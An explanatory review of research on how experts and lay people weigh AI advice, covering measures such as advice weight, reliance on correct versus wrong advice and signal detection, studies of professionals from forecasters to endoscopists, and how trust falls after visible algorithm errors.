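# How experts' blanket distrust of AI advice can turn into uncritical acceptance

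## What it means to follow or discount AI advice

Doctors, analysts, forecasters and other professionals increasingly make judgments with an AI system's answer in front of them, and in several experiments they have given that answer less weight than its accuracy deserved. Can experts who reject all AI advice end up accepting all of it? If so, they would lose a safeguard, because rejecting all advice stops wrong answers along with right ones, and once experts no longer do that, nothing may be left to stop the wrong ones.

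Answering this takes some vocabulary, because "following advice" and "distrusting AI" each cover several things that researchers measure separately.

### The advice experiment

In the standard experiment a person answers a question, sees a piece of advice, and then answers the same question again. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, the judge being the person who decides. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, ran it with a photograph. Their 202 participants guessed the weight of the person in the picture, read an estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Because the first guess is on record, the second shows how far the advice moved them. The usual measure of that movement is the advice weight:

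advice weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 149 has moved 6 of the 20 pounds between their guess and the advice, which gives an advice weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it outright.

People usually move toward advice less than they should. When the adviser is one other person picked at random, the best general policy is to average the two answers, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Yet Logg and colleagues put the typical weight in earlier research, where the advisers were human, at 0.30 to 0.35. So a low weight on AI advice is not by itself evidence of distrust in AI; part of it is attachment to one's own first answer. That attachment varies with the setting. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the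 Age of Personal AI*, had 69 people play a forecasting game that sometimes showed two AI recommendations at once. In those rounds, the players left roughly a third of the weight on their own first forecast, about what they would leave if they weighted all three opinions equally.

The formula for advice weight is undefined when the first estimate already equals the advice, and it turns negative when someone moves away from the advice, so researchers have to decide how to cap it. More seriously, it doesn't measure whether the advice was right, so a weight of 0.1 could mean that someone sensibly discounted bad advice or wasted good advice.

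### Trust and reliance

Trust is what a person expects of an adviser, while reliance is whether the person acts on the advice. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it (one common item is "I think I can trust the AI") and reliance by watching what they do. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out that either can occur without the other. A customer may distrust a bank adviser but still take the advice as the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

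People's stated trust in a machine is usually only loosely related to how much they use it. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected the correlations between the two from earlier studies of automated aids. The weighted average was 0.15, which means that trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences between people in how much they used the aid. This average is rough, because the separate correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71 and some came from samples of 6 or 18 people. Newer work with AI advice gives somewhat higher figures. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) found that stated trust explained 5.8% of the variation in reliance among 223 dermatologists judging skin lesions. The strongest link among these recent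 results comes from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which found a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed it, leaving more than four fifths of the variation unexplained.

A single experiment can also find a difference in trust without one in reliance, or the reverse. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much of a £97 lottery prize to give to a charity. Those who discussed the decision with a chatbot rated their adviser 0.92 standard deviations more trustworthy than those who discussed it with another person, but their donations did not differ significantly, averaging £25.80 after the chatbot and £28.30 after the human. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked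 three stocks, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. When the AI tied its arguments to the participant's own circumstances and values, the share who changed their ranking rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, with no detectable change in how trustworthy they found the AI. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because the obstacles to using an expert were social.

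The low correlations compare different people with one another, whereas an expert's shift from rejection to acceptance happens within one person over time. A trusting person and a sceptic might use an aid equally often, and both might use it more as it proved reliable. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) looked separately at experiments that varied the aid's reliability, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, by contrast, people's use of the aid rose or fell with its reliability while their trust ratings stayed the same. So a trust questionnaire can overstate a change in behaviour or fail to detect it.

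Stated trust may do a little better at predicting how often people look at what the machine is doing. In Patton's review, the correlation was −0.31 after one dissimilar study was excluded, meaning that people who reported more trust tended to check less often. That figure is based on only three correlations, one of them from six people, but it deserves attention because people would notice an error by looking.

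### Aversion and appreciation

Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs better, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published the best-known demonstration in 2015. Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when told it comes from an algorithm than when told it comes from a person. In the photograph experiment, all participants received the same advice of 163 pounds. Those who read that it came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, while those who read that it came from other people gave it 0.30.

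Both findings can be true because the studies tested different situations. In the 2015 study, aversion was a reaction to watching an algorithm make mistakes, and participants who had not watched it perform chose the algorithm more often than the human. Logg and colleagues' participants had seen no mistakes either. They also compared one outside adviser with another, and the preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. It was also weaker among professional forecasters.

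Whether people follow AI advice also depends on the task. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies and found appreciation (0.27 standard deviations) where people thought the AI more capable than a human and saw no need for personal treatment. Where either condition failed, they found aversion, and the effect was larger (0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as an example of the first case and therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples of the second. A separate meta-analysis of consumers by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) found a mild average aversion of 0.21 and attributed part of the resistance in the literature to how researchers study it. Because the effect changes direction between settings, an overall average is not much use for predicting what a given radiologist or analyst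 will do.

The terms "appreciation" and "aversion" also don't distinguish good judgment from bad. Someone with strong appreciation can accept every error the AI makes, and someone with strong aversion can reject every good suggestion.

### Counting right and wrong switches

Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that take correctness into account. Both use only cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice disagree and one of them is right.

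Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people adopt correct advice. It is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people resist wrong advice. It is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer, out of those where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong. Both measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because when a doctor and an AI both say "benign", nobody can tell whether the doctor relied on the AI or on their own judgment. For the same reason, the experiment has to record the person's answer before they see the advice. Otherwise, people who reached the AI's answer independently can't be distinguished from those who deferred to it.

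Suppose an analyst works through 100 yes-or-no cases. The analyst and the AI are both right at first in 60 and both wrong in 10. In 20 the analyst is wrong and the AI right, and in the last 10 the analyst is right and the AI wrong. Only those 30 disagreements enter the two measures. Here is how four ways of handling them come out, assuming that the analyst sticks with the shared answer wherever the two agree:

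| How the analyst treats disagreement | Adoption of correct advice | Resistance to wrong advice | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs each case, with some success | 15 of 20 (75%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 82 |
| Always accepts the AI's answer | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) | 80 |
| Always refuses it | 0 of 20 (0%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 70 |
| Accepts half the time, at random | 10 of 20 (50%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 75 |

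A study needs both measures because a person can score 100% on either one without thinking, by always accepting advice or by always refusing it. Someone who accepts advice at a fixed rate, whatever it says, adopts correct advice at that rate and resists wrong advice the rest of the time. The two percentages then add up to 100, as they do in the last three rows. A total well above 100 is a sign that the person is somehow telling correct advice from wrong advice.

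In Küper and colleagues' study, dermatologists kept their right answer against wrong advice in 487 of 569 cases, or 85.6%. They adopted correct advice in only 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10.0%, so the first figure mostly reflects how seldom they changed their answers. The two rates add up to about 96. People who switched equally often whether the advice was right or wrong would score 100. (The scoring was somewhat harsh on the advice, because doctors answered on a sliding scale whose middle counted as wrong, which made a right answer easier to lose than to gain.) Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment asked lay people to spot fake hotel reviews. Without explanations from the AI, participants adopted correct advice 29.6% of the time and resisted wrong advice 71.9% of the time. The sum, about 101, suggests that they could barely recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues take the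 second figure as a sign that they could.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for 46 physicians answering dermatology questions. Their adoption was 64.3% and their resistance 64.6%, a total near 129. These physicians distinguished right from wrong advice to a fair degree, but the measures do not show how. People tend to be more confident in their answers when they are right, so someone who kept only their confident answers would total more than 100 without evaluating the advice.

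Chanda and colleagues also say that automation bias would appear on this scale as high adoption of correct advice with almost no resistance to wrong advice. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong output when one's own judgment or the available evidence would have given the right answer. A simple agreement rate can hide it, because a person who agrees with everything an AI says will seem to use it very well if the AI is right 95% of the time. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) warn against treating that kind of score as evidence of appropriate reliance. Their review covers 22 studies that measured reliance against correctness. Twenty of those used novices, so the evidence is thinnest for people who might know enough to catch an error.

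### From a number to an argument

The advice in most of these experiments was very short. Logg and colleagues' participants read one number and a phrase about its source. The dermatologists saw a mark on a slider, and the readers of hotel reviews were told in one sentence that the AI had classified the review as fake. Rahman and colleagues note that most research on AI-assisted decisions still gives people a single prediction, sometimes with an explanation, to accept or override.

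People now often get advice in a different form. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study read an answer that cited medical sources. In the charity experiment, the chatbot wrote about 525 words per conversation, compared with 64.5 for the human advisers, and gave reasons for its recommendations much more often. Rahman and colleagues scripted their AI to argue in stages. It first gave a full ranking of the stocks and asked why the participant had favoured their own top pick. It then defended its ranking with figures while acknowledging the strengths of the lower-ranked stocks.

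Such conversations are harder to score because neither the donation nor the stock ranking had a correct answer, so adoption of correct advice and resistance to wrong advice can't be measured. Rahman and colleagues could still adapt advice weight by dividing the distance a participant's ranking moved towards the AI's by the initial distance between the two.

The longer form also changes what an expert can do with the advice. Given a bare "163 pounds", the reader can only compare it with their own guess and ask who or what produced it, which is source checking. Discounting the number because of its source may be crude, but the reader has little else to go on. An argued answer also allows content checking, which means judging the claim and the reasons for it. An expert who dismisses two pages of reasons as readily as a single number misses that opportunity, though those pages can also make a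 wrong answer far more persuasive.

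## Blanket and selective discounting, and which of them experts show

Two analysts can reject most of an AI's advice for different reasons. One rejects it because it comes from an AI, while the other reads each answer and rejects the ones that look wrong. Their average advice weights might be identical, but if both later came to trust the AI, only the second would still have a way of catching its mistakes.

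### A test that separates the two

Blanket discounting means giving AI advice little weight whether it is right or wrong. Selective discounting means rejecting wrong advice more often than correct advice because of its content. The two can be distinguished by comparing how often a person follows correct advice with how often they follow wrong advice. If the rates are equal (so that adoption of correct advice and resistance to wrong advice add up to 100%), the discounting is blanket. A higher rate for correct advice suggests selectivity but doesn't prove it. Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate reliance that rests on the same comparison, under which people have to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and then act on the difference.

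Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study tasks such as picking out a faint signal from noise, puts numbers on this. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, treat correct advice as the signal. Let H be the share of correct advice that a person follows and F the share of wrong advice that they follow. Then

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

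where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1). Discrimination is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. Response bias measures a person's general willingness to accept advice, regardless of its quality. It is positive for someone who tends to reject advice and negative for someone who tends to accept it.

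So blanket discounting and uncritical acceptance both have roughly zero discrimination, but they have opposite response biases. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which discusses testing how well job candidates check AI-written work, similarly describes over-reliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. The best threshold depends on how common errors are and how serious each kind of mistake is.

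Take 100 disagreements between a person and an AI on questions with two possible answers. One side must be right each time, and suppose that the AI is right in 60 cases and the person in 40. Three people might handle these cases as follows:

| Advice the person follows | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final answers right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of all advice | 18 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 46 | 0 | 0.52 |
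| 80% of correct and 15% of wrong advice | 48 of 60 | 6 of 40 | 82 | 1.88 | 0.10 |
| 95% of all advice | 57 of 60 | 38 of 40 | 59 | 0 | −1.64 |

The person who follows 30% of all advice gains 18 right answers from the AI and keeps 28 of their own, for a total of 46. The person who follows 95% gains 57 and keeps 2, for a total of 59. Neither can tell correct advice from wrong, so they differ only in how willing they are to follow it.

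If one person moved from following 30% of the advice to following 95%, their score would rise from 46 to 59. A manager who saw only the scores would call that progress, and on these numbers it would be, but the person would also accept 38 wrong answers instead of 12. Someone who follows a fixed share r of the advice ends with 40 + 20r right answers, which can never exceed the 60 the AI gets right alone. Scoring higher requires following the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

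### Judging the source and judging the content

Equal or unequal rates show the result of a person's decisions, but not how the person reached them. To describe how, it helps to distinguish source checking from content checking, two ways people protect themselves against misinformation according to *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber et al., 2010). A listener who checks the source asks whether the speaker is competent and means well, while one who checks the content asks whether the claim fits what they already know.

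A listener can reject a claim by checking only its source, without considering the evidence, as when a drunk in the street announces that there is a white elephant around the corner. Vervet and rhesus monkeys similarly stop reacting to alarm calls from an individual that has raised a series of false alarms. Sperber and colleagues suspect that the monkeys treat such calls as noise rather than considering and rejecting them. An expert who skips past whatever the AI has written treats it in much the same way.

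Checking the content of a claim begins with understanding it, which requires a listener to recall related beliefs. Sperber and colleagues argue that this often reveals contradictions. The listener then has to give up either the old belief or some confidence in the speaker. Arguments depend on this kind of checking, because someone who offers an argument wants the listener to accept the conclusion based on the premises, not the speaker's authority. A listener who judges only the source can't detect a bad argument from a trusted adviser.

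Blanket discounting often goes with source checking, and selective discounting with content checking. But selective discounting does not require content checking, because a person who knows something about the case can follow correct advice more often than wrong advice without examining the advice.

Figures that Berger and colleagues collected for another purpose demonstrate this. They pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right. When the AI was wrong and their own answer was correct, they adopted its answer in 20% of cases. These rates give a discrimination of about 0.4 and a clear bias towards rejecting advice.

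Berger and colleagues also tried having a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settle each disagreement. These tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of cases where it was right and 53% of cases where it was wrong, a discrimination of about 0.5. They therefore separated correct from wrong answers about as well as people who had seen the advice. The calculation is rough because it uses averages over very different tasks, but it suggests that a modest gap between the two rates is weak evidence that anyone examined the advice.

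People who were better at the task weren't systematically better at judging advice either. Berger and colleagues divided people by their accuracy without AI and found no systematic difference between high and low performers in discrimination or response bias.

### National security professionals

Experiment 4 by Logg and colleagues is a clear case of professionals giving AI advice little weight. They compared 70 people who worked in US national security, mostly government employees and contractors, with 301 lay people from an online panel. Everyone estimated the weight of the person in the same photograph as before and then made three forecasts: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and whether the United Kingdom would formally start leaving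 the European Union before July 2017. After each first answer, participants saw a number labelled as coming from either an algorithm or people.

Lay people gave the number more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm, while the professionals gave it little weight under either label. Logg and colleagues plot the average weights for each question without giving exact values, but they state that the professionals' weights were below the 0.30 typical of research on advice. The overall gap between professionals and lay people was 0.60 standard deviations.

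So the professionals were discounting advice in general, not algorithms in particular. Logg and colleagues liken them to attorneys in an earlier study, who gave less weight to advice on a verdict than law students did. Watching AI succeed may change the mind of someone who thinks poorly of it, but someone who ignores advice because they are sure of their own judgment may need to see that judgment fail.

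Discounting the advice made the professionals' forecasts less accurate, though the evidence for how much is thin. Logg and colleagues scored the forecasts with the Brier score, a measure of squared error that runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Professionals and lay people were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human. When it was labelled as algorithmic, lay people were more accurate, because they moved their forecasts towards the advice and the professionals mostly did not.

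But this result rests on three forecasts, two of which were close calls. The advice gave a 12% chance of sanctions, which came on 29 December 2016, so it scored a poor 1.55. If the sanctions had come three days later, it would have scored 0.03. The advice gave Tesla a 20% chance of reaching the mark and scored 0.08 when Tesla missed by 3,770 cars. If Tesla had sold that many more, the score would have been 1.28. Over all three questions the advice averaged 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 from answering "50%" every time.

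The experiment also can't show whether the discounting was blanket in the strict sense, because the advice on each question was a single number with no reasons. The low weight experts gave it under both labels fits blanket discounting, but it also fits experts who would have read a good argument if the advice had included one.

Some intelligence professionals seem to dislike the machine itself. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023) reports that people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with more sophisticated algorithms. When the AI explained more, they said they relied on it more, but their decisions showed no such increase. They disliked the AI less when they could choose how much explanation to see.

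### Quiz players who rarely went wrong

Experts look much better in a study of competitive quizzing. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed nine teams and picked AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with confidence scores and short explanations, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. When a team was wrong and an AI had the right answer, the team failed to switch in only 3.9% of cases. When the team was right and an AI was wrong, the AI misled it in only 1.7% of cases.

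Those rates imply a discrimination of nearly 4, far above anything in the worked example. Much of it may reflect the players' awareness of whether they knew the answer, since a team that knows the answer will not easily give it up and a team with no idea has nothing to lose by switching. In about half of all cases, the players had no answer or no confidence in one, and they then took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of those cases. So in roughly one decision in eight, a team with no firm answer adopted a wrong one from an AI. The 1.7% figure excludes these cases because it covers only teams that started with the right answer. A wrong guess in a quiz is little worse than a blank, but the same habit could do harm in a clinic.

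Gor and colleagues also examined why teams revised their answers. One of the researchers, an experienced quiz player, watched the recordings and noted the grounds for each revision. Teams chose an answer that both AIs gave in 54.8% of cases and used their own knowledge of the subject in 35.0%. Explanations decided only 4.4%. A team that relies on agreement between two AIs is judging the sources rather than the reasons for the answer, whereas a team that tests an answer against its own knowledge is checking its content.

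Teams occasionally did use the AIs' explanations. In one round, the players' guess matched the answer of an AI that was 95% confident, while the other AI disagreed with 80% confidence. The players read both explanations, preferred the one that cited the text of the question, and switched to the less confident AI's answer, which was correct.

The cases where the two AIs disagreed provide better evidence of selectivity. Over the rounds, the share of these cases in which teams picked the right AI rose from 27.1% to 75.0%. Gor and colleagues point out that blind deference would have left it near 50%. But the players were still easily reassured. When one AI repeated a team's wrong answer and the other AI had the right one, the team stayed wrong 64.5% of the time. Strong quiz teams did not always use AI well either. One relied on it too little, while a weak team relied on it too much.

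### Cadets who seldom changed their minds

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same experiment in 2022. Participants had a few seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from "an AI" or "a human analyst", with a note on how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, and could change their answer.

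The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, the cadets in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's.

Those numbers have other possible explanations. Whatever the advice, cadets changed their answers only a little more than half as often as the public (6.5% against 11.6%). People who are generally reluctant to change their answers will follow less wrong advice, even if they can't tell it from good advice. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% right in practice rounds, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. However, Kahn and colleagues found that the difference in following wrong advice remained after they adjusted for practice scores.

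The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to use. Kahn and colleagues describe a comparison limited to trials where the advice contradicted the participant's first answer. But the comparison includes 516 cadet trials, which is about the total number of easier trials with AI-labelled advice (236 cadets did five each, and about 44% of trials carried that label). The count therefore seems to include trials where the participant and the AI agreed from the start. If so, in many of the apparent rejections the participant kept an answer that already matched the advice.

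Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had undergone extensive testing as when testing was still going on (8.5% against 4.6%), a distinction the young public sample ignored. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to the cadets. Considering how well a source has been tested is sensible, but it couldn't help them in this experiment, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random and the tested adviser was no more accurate than the untested one. The cadets were also students, so the study is better evidence about the effects of training than about those of long experience.

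### Endoscopists and radiologists

The evidence from medicine is more direct, because the right diagnosis is known and the doctors do the same work every day. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) asked 22 endoscopists to assess 96 videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. They did this with and without an AI that highlighted suspicious areas. In about 16% of decisions, the doctors made the wrong diagnosis even though the AI was right.

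That figure covers only correct advice, so it can't show whether the discounting was blanket or selective. The article's counts of changed and unchanged diagnoses cover both correct and wrong advice. Doctors who started out wrong adopted the AI's correct diagnosis in 86 of 240 cases (36%), while those who started out right followed wrong AI advice in 20 of 70 (29%). With so few cases of wrong advice, chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

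Only four of the 22 were experts in the condition. They adopted correct advice in 16 of 57 cases and followed wrong advice in 5 of 18, or 28% in both. Blanket discounting would produce this pattern, but with only four people and 18 cases of wrong advice, many other explanations could fit too.

In interviews, doctors often couldn't give a specific reason for disregarding the AI and said that it "did not feel right". Dislike of the tool probably doesn't explain this, because experts rated its usability higher than non-experts did (85.6 against 73.5 out of 100). Perhaps the experts thought the tool was meant for others, since 87.5% of the 16 doctors who answered the survey recommended AI for inexperienced examiners but only 56.3% recommended it for experts in Barrett's oesophagus.

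Endoscopists were more selective in a colonoscopy study by Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*. Twenty-one endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 videos with and without AI support. The AI's opinion influenced them more when it was right (an odds ratio of 3.48) than when it was wrong (1.85, where 1 would mean no influence). Reverberi and colleagues' explanation is that each doctor weighed the two opinions by estimating, case by case, how reliable they and the AI were. Such weighing is selective, though it doesn't require examining the AI's reasons. The doctors with AI support did better than either the doctors or the AI alone.

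Experts can rate AI advice lower than human advice without discounting it in their decisions. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors accurate or inaccurate advice on X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. Radiologists rated the quality of the advice lower when it was labelled as AI. But the label did not affect the accuracy of their diagnoses, which was 40.1% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice. Their lower opinion of AI advice therefore gave them no visible protection against its errors.

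Experts may not all share this low opinion either. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up that used the same materials, found that the label hardly affected the ratings. This may be because participants in the earlier study had also seen the AI give wrong advice. Experience within a specialty may matter too. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites evidence that experienced radiologists are more likely to ignore correct AI advice, while novices are more easily misled.

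### Distrusting AI on one kind of question

Some experts would be hard to classify. A physician might believe an AI about drug doses but not about rare diseases, and never read its reasons on either subject. Her distrust isn't total and may be well founded, but it's unclear whether it counts as selective.

Suppose she and the AI disagree on 50 questions about doses, of which the AI gets 40 right, and 50 about rare diseases, of which it gets 20 right. She follows 90% of its advice on doses and 10% of its advice on rare diseases. In total, she follows 38 of its 60 correct answers (63%) and 12 of its 40 wrong ones (30%). These two rates differ a good deal, so she appears selective. She also gets 66 answers right, more than the 60 she would get by always accepting its advice.

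Within each subject, however, she follows correct and wrong advice equally often. She knows which subjects the AI tends to be reliable on but can't tell whether a particular answer is right. Her overall gap comes entirely from source checking, which she does separately for each subject. Sperber and colleagues describe this kind of trust with the example of Joan, whom people can generally trust on Japanese prints, though less so when she is selling one. They add that adjusting trust this finely takes effort, and that people often rely on a general impression instead.

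Selective discounting means rejecting advice because of its content, so the fair test is to compare how an expert responds to correct and wrong advice on the same kind of question. By that standard, the physician is a blanket discounter on rare diseases and an uncritical accepter on doses, where she already accepts nine out of ten wrong answers. If the AI improved on rare diseases and she came to trust it there as she does on doses, she would also accept nine in ten of its remaining errors.

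Distrust by subject can still help. The quiz players acted on it when they muted an AI teammate, blocking its answer before they knew what it would be. Gor and colleagues found that teams muted up to 30% more on subjects where the AIs were weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving the AIs on. But muting could protect them only on subjects where they expected errors.

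### How far experts' discounting is blanket

The groups whose answers allow the comparison vary widely. The first two rows below use the figures for dermatologists and physicians from the studies by Küper, Chanda and their colleagues:

| Group | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223 dermatologists judging skin lesions (Küper and colleagues) | 10% | 14% | −0.2 |
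| 46 physicians answering dermatology questions (Chanda and colleagues) | 64% | 35% | 0.7 |
| 4 experts in Barrett's oesophagus (Roser and colleagues) | 28% | 28% | 0.0 |
| 18 other endoscopists (Roser and colleagues) | 38% | 29% | 0.3 |
| 23 quiz players in teams (Gor and colleagues) | about 96% | about 2% | about 3.8 |

The dermatologists come closest to a well-supported case of blanket discounting. They changed few answers, and did so no more often after correct advice than after wrong advice, although the harsh scoring of their answers may have pushed the figure below zero. The Barrett's experts also fit this description, but there is far less evidence for them. The national security professionals clearly gave advice little weight, but nobody measured whether they treated good and bad advice alike. The physicians, the quiz players and the endoscopists who judged colonoscopies followed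 correct advice more often than wrong advice.

Some groups of experts discount AI advice on some tasks whatever it says, but this isn't a general rule. There is stronger evidence that experts seldom decide whether to take advice by examining the AI's reasons. Often the AI gave no reasons, and when the quiz players did see explanations, these rarely determined their decision. Most of the selectivity in these studies could come from people knowing the subject or knowing when they were unsure. Those abilities don't depend on distrusting AI, so they could remain even if trust rose. They help least on questions where the expert has no firm answer, and on those questions the quiz players accepted the AI's suggestion almost every time.

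## How trust falls after a visible error, and when it returns

Some experts may distrust AI because they have seen it make mistakes. How long their distrust lasts depends on how much trust they lose after an error and whether later correct answers restore it. Researchers have studied this mostly with students and paid online participants, so most of the findings are not direct evidence about experts.

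### Watching a better forecaster make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people respond to watching an algorithm forecast. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They read a few facts about real past applicants, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and predicted how each applicant ranked among classmates on a mix of grades, classmates' respect and career success. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same facts.

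One group first practised on 15 applicants and learned the true result each time. A second group watched the model forecast 15 applicants, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their bonus on the next ten applicants would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. They earned a dollar for each chosen forecast within 5 percentiles of the true result. The largest experiment used the same four groups, but its 1,036 online participants guessed where US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers.

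The table combines the average errors from the practice stage with counts of choices that *An example data analysis* and *Reproducing the original findings* took from the original data:

| | Business students | Airline passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average error | 23 percentiles | 4.4 ranks |
| Participants' average error | 27 percentiles | 8.3 ranks |
| Chose the model without having seen it forecast | 116 of 181 (64%) | 302 of 528 (57%) |
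| Chose the model after seeing it forecast | 44 of 180 (24%) | 217 of 508 (43%) |

People who had seen how the model performed chose it much less often, although it was more accurate than they were. Seeing their own larger errors had no measurable effect on their choices. Pride in their own forecasts can't fully explain the drop, because it appeared again when 354 new participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of practice forecasts saw the model do better. Even they chose it less often than people who had never seen its forecasts, though in one experiment that difference could be due to chance.

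These experiments do not show that a single error destroys trust. The model's forecasts in the admissions task earned an average bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10, so they were within 5 percentiles of the truth only about 18% of the time. A typical participant who watched the model would have seen about 12 misses in 15 forecasts.

The fall in trust was also partly a correction. People who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would come within 5 percentiles 47% of the time. Those who had seen only the model's forecasts guessed 28%, which was closer to the truth but still too high. They overestimated their own accuracy even more, guessing 33% when participants managed about 14%.

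The group that saw both sets of forecasts is harder to explain. On average they guessed that the model would come close 37% of the time and they themselves 32%, yet only 21 of the 90 chose the model. Dietvorst and colleagues found across their experiments that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. People who had thought the model clearly better dropped it once they came to see the two as about equal, so a loss of confidence can have a large effect on behaviour.

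Participants in the experiments also had to use the model's forecasts for every applicant or for none, so anyone who gave up the model lost its good forecasts along with its bad ones. This resembles blanket discounting, but the experiments' design produced it. Some participants might have been selective if they could have chosen case by case.

### Why people might judge a machine's errors more harshly

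One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. Dzindolet and colleagues called this expectation the perfect automation schema, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes their finding that people who held it more strongly lost more trust after an error. The schema combines high expectations of a machine with the belief that a machine either works or doesn't, and a person may hold one without the other.

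In two studies, Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, measured high expectations of automation and all-or-none beliefs about it separately, and found that they were only weakly related. People with stronger all-or-none beliefs lost more trust after an automated aid made errors, but high expectations were not associated with a greater loss of trust.

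All-or-none thinking is reasonable for some machines. If a calculator gives 54 for 7 × 8, its owner should stop using it, because a working calculator never makes that mistake. But a forecasting model that misses by ten percentiles may still be as accurate as a forecast can be. Someone who judges the model by the same standard as the calculator will take an ordinary miss as proof that it is broken.

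Dietvorst and colleagues' data also give little support to the idea that trust fell mainly because the model disappointed people's expectations. People who had seen no forecasts did expect too much, thinking the model would get 30 of the 50 states exactly right when it got 6. But in a smaller run of the airline task, participants who had watched the model rated its performance as about what they had expected. Participants also thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast, whether or not they had watched it. This counts against another explanation Dietvorst and colleagues considered, that people prefer humans because they think a human has a better chance of a perfect forecast.

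The psychologist Tania Lombrozo suggested another explanation in WPSU's *Embrace Your Inner Algorithm* (2015). If people assume that an algorithm follows simple, fixed rules, an error suggests that the rules are bad and that the error will recur. They can explain a human error in more ways and expect the person to improve. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which fits this explanation. If Lombrozo is right, people might forgive an AI system more readily when they believe it learns.

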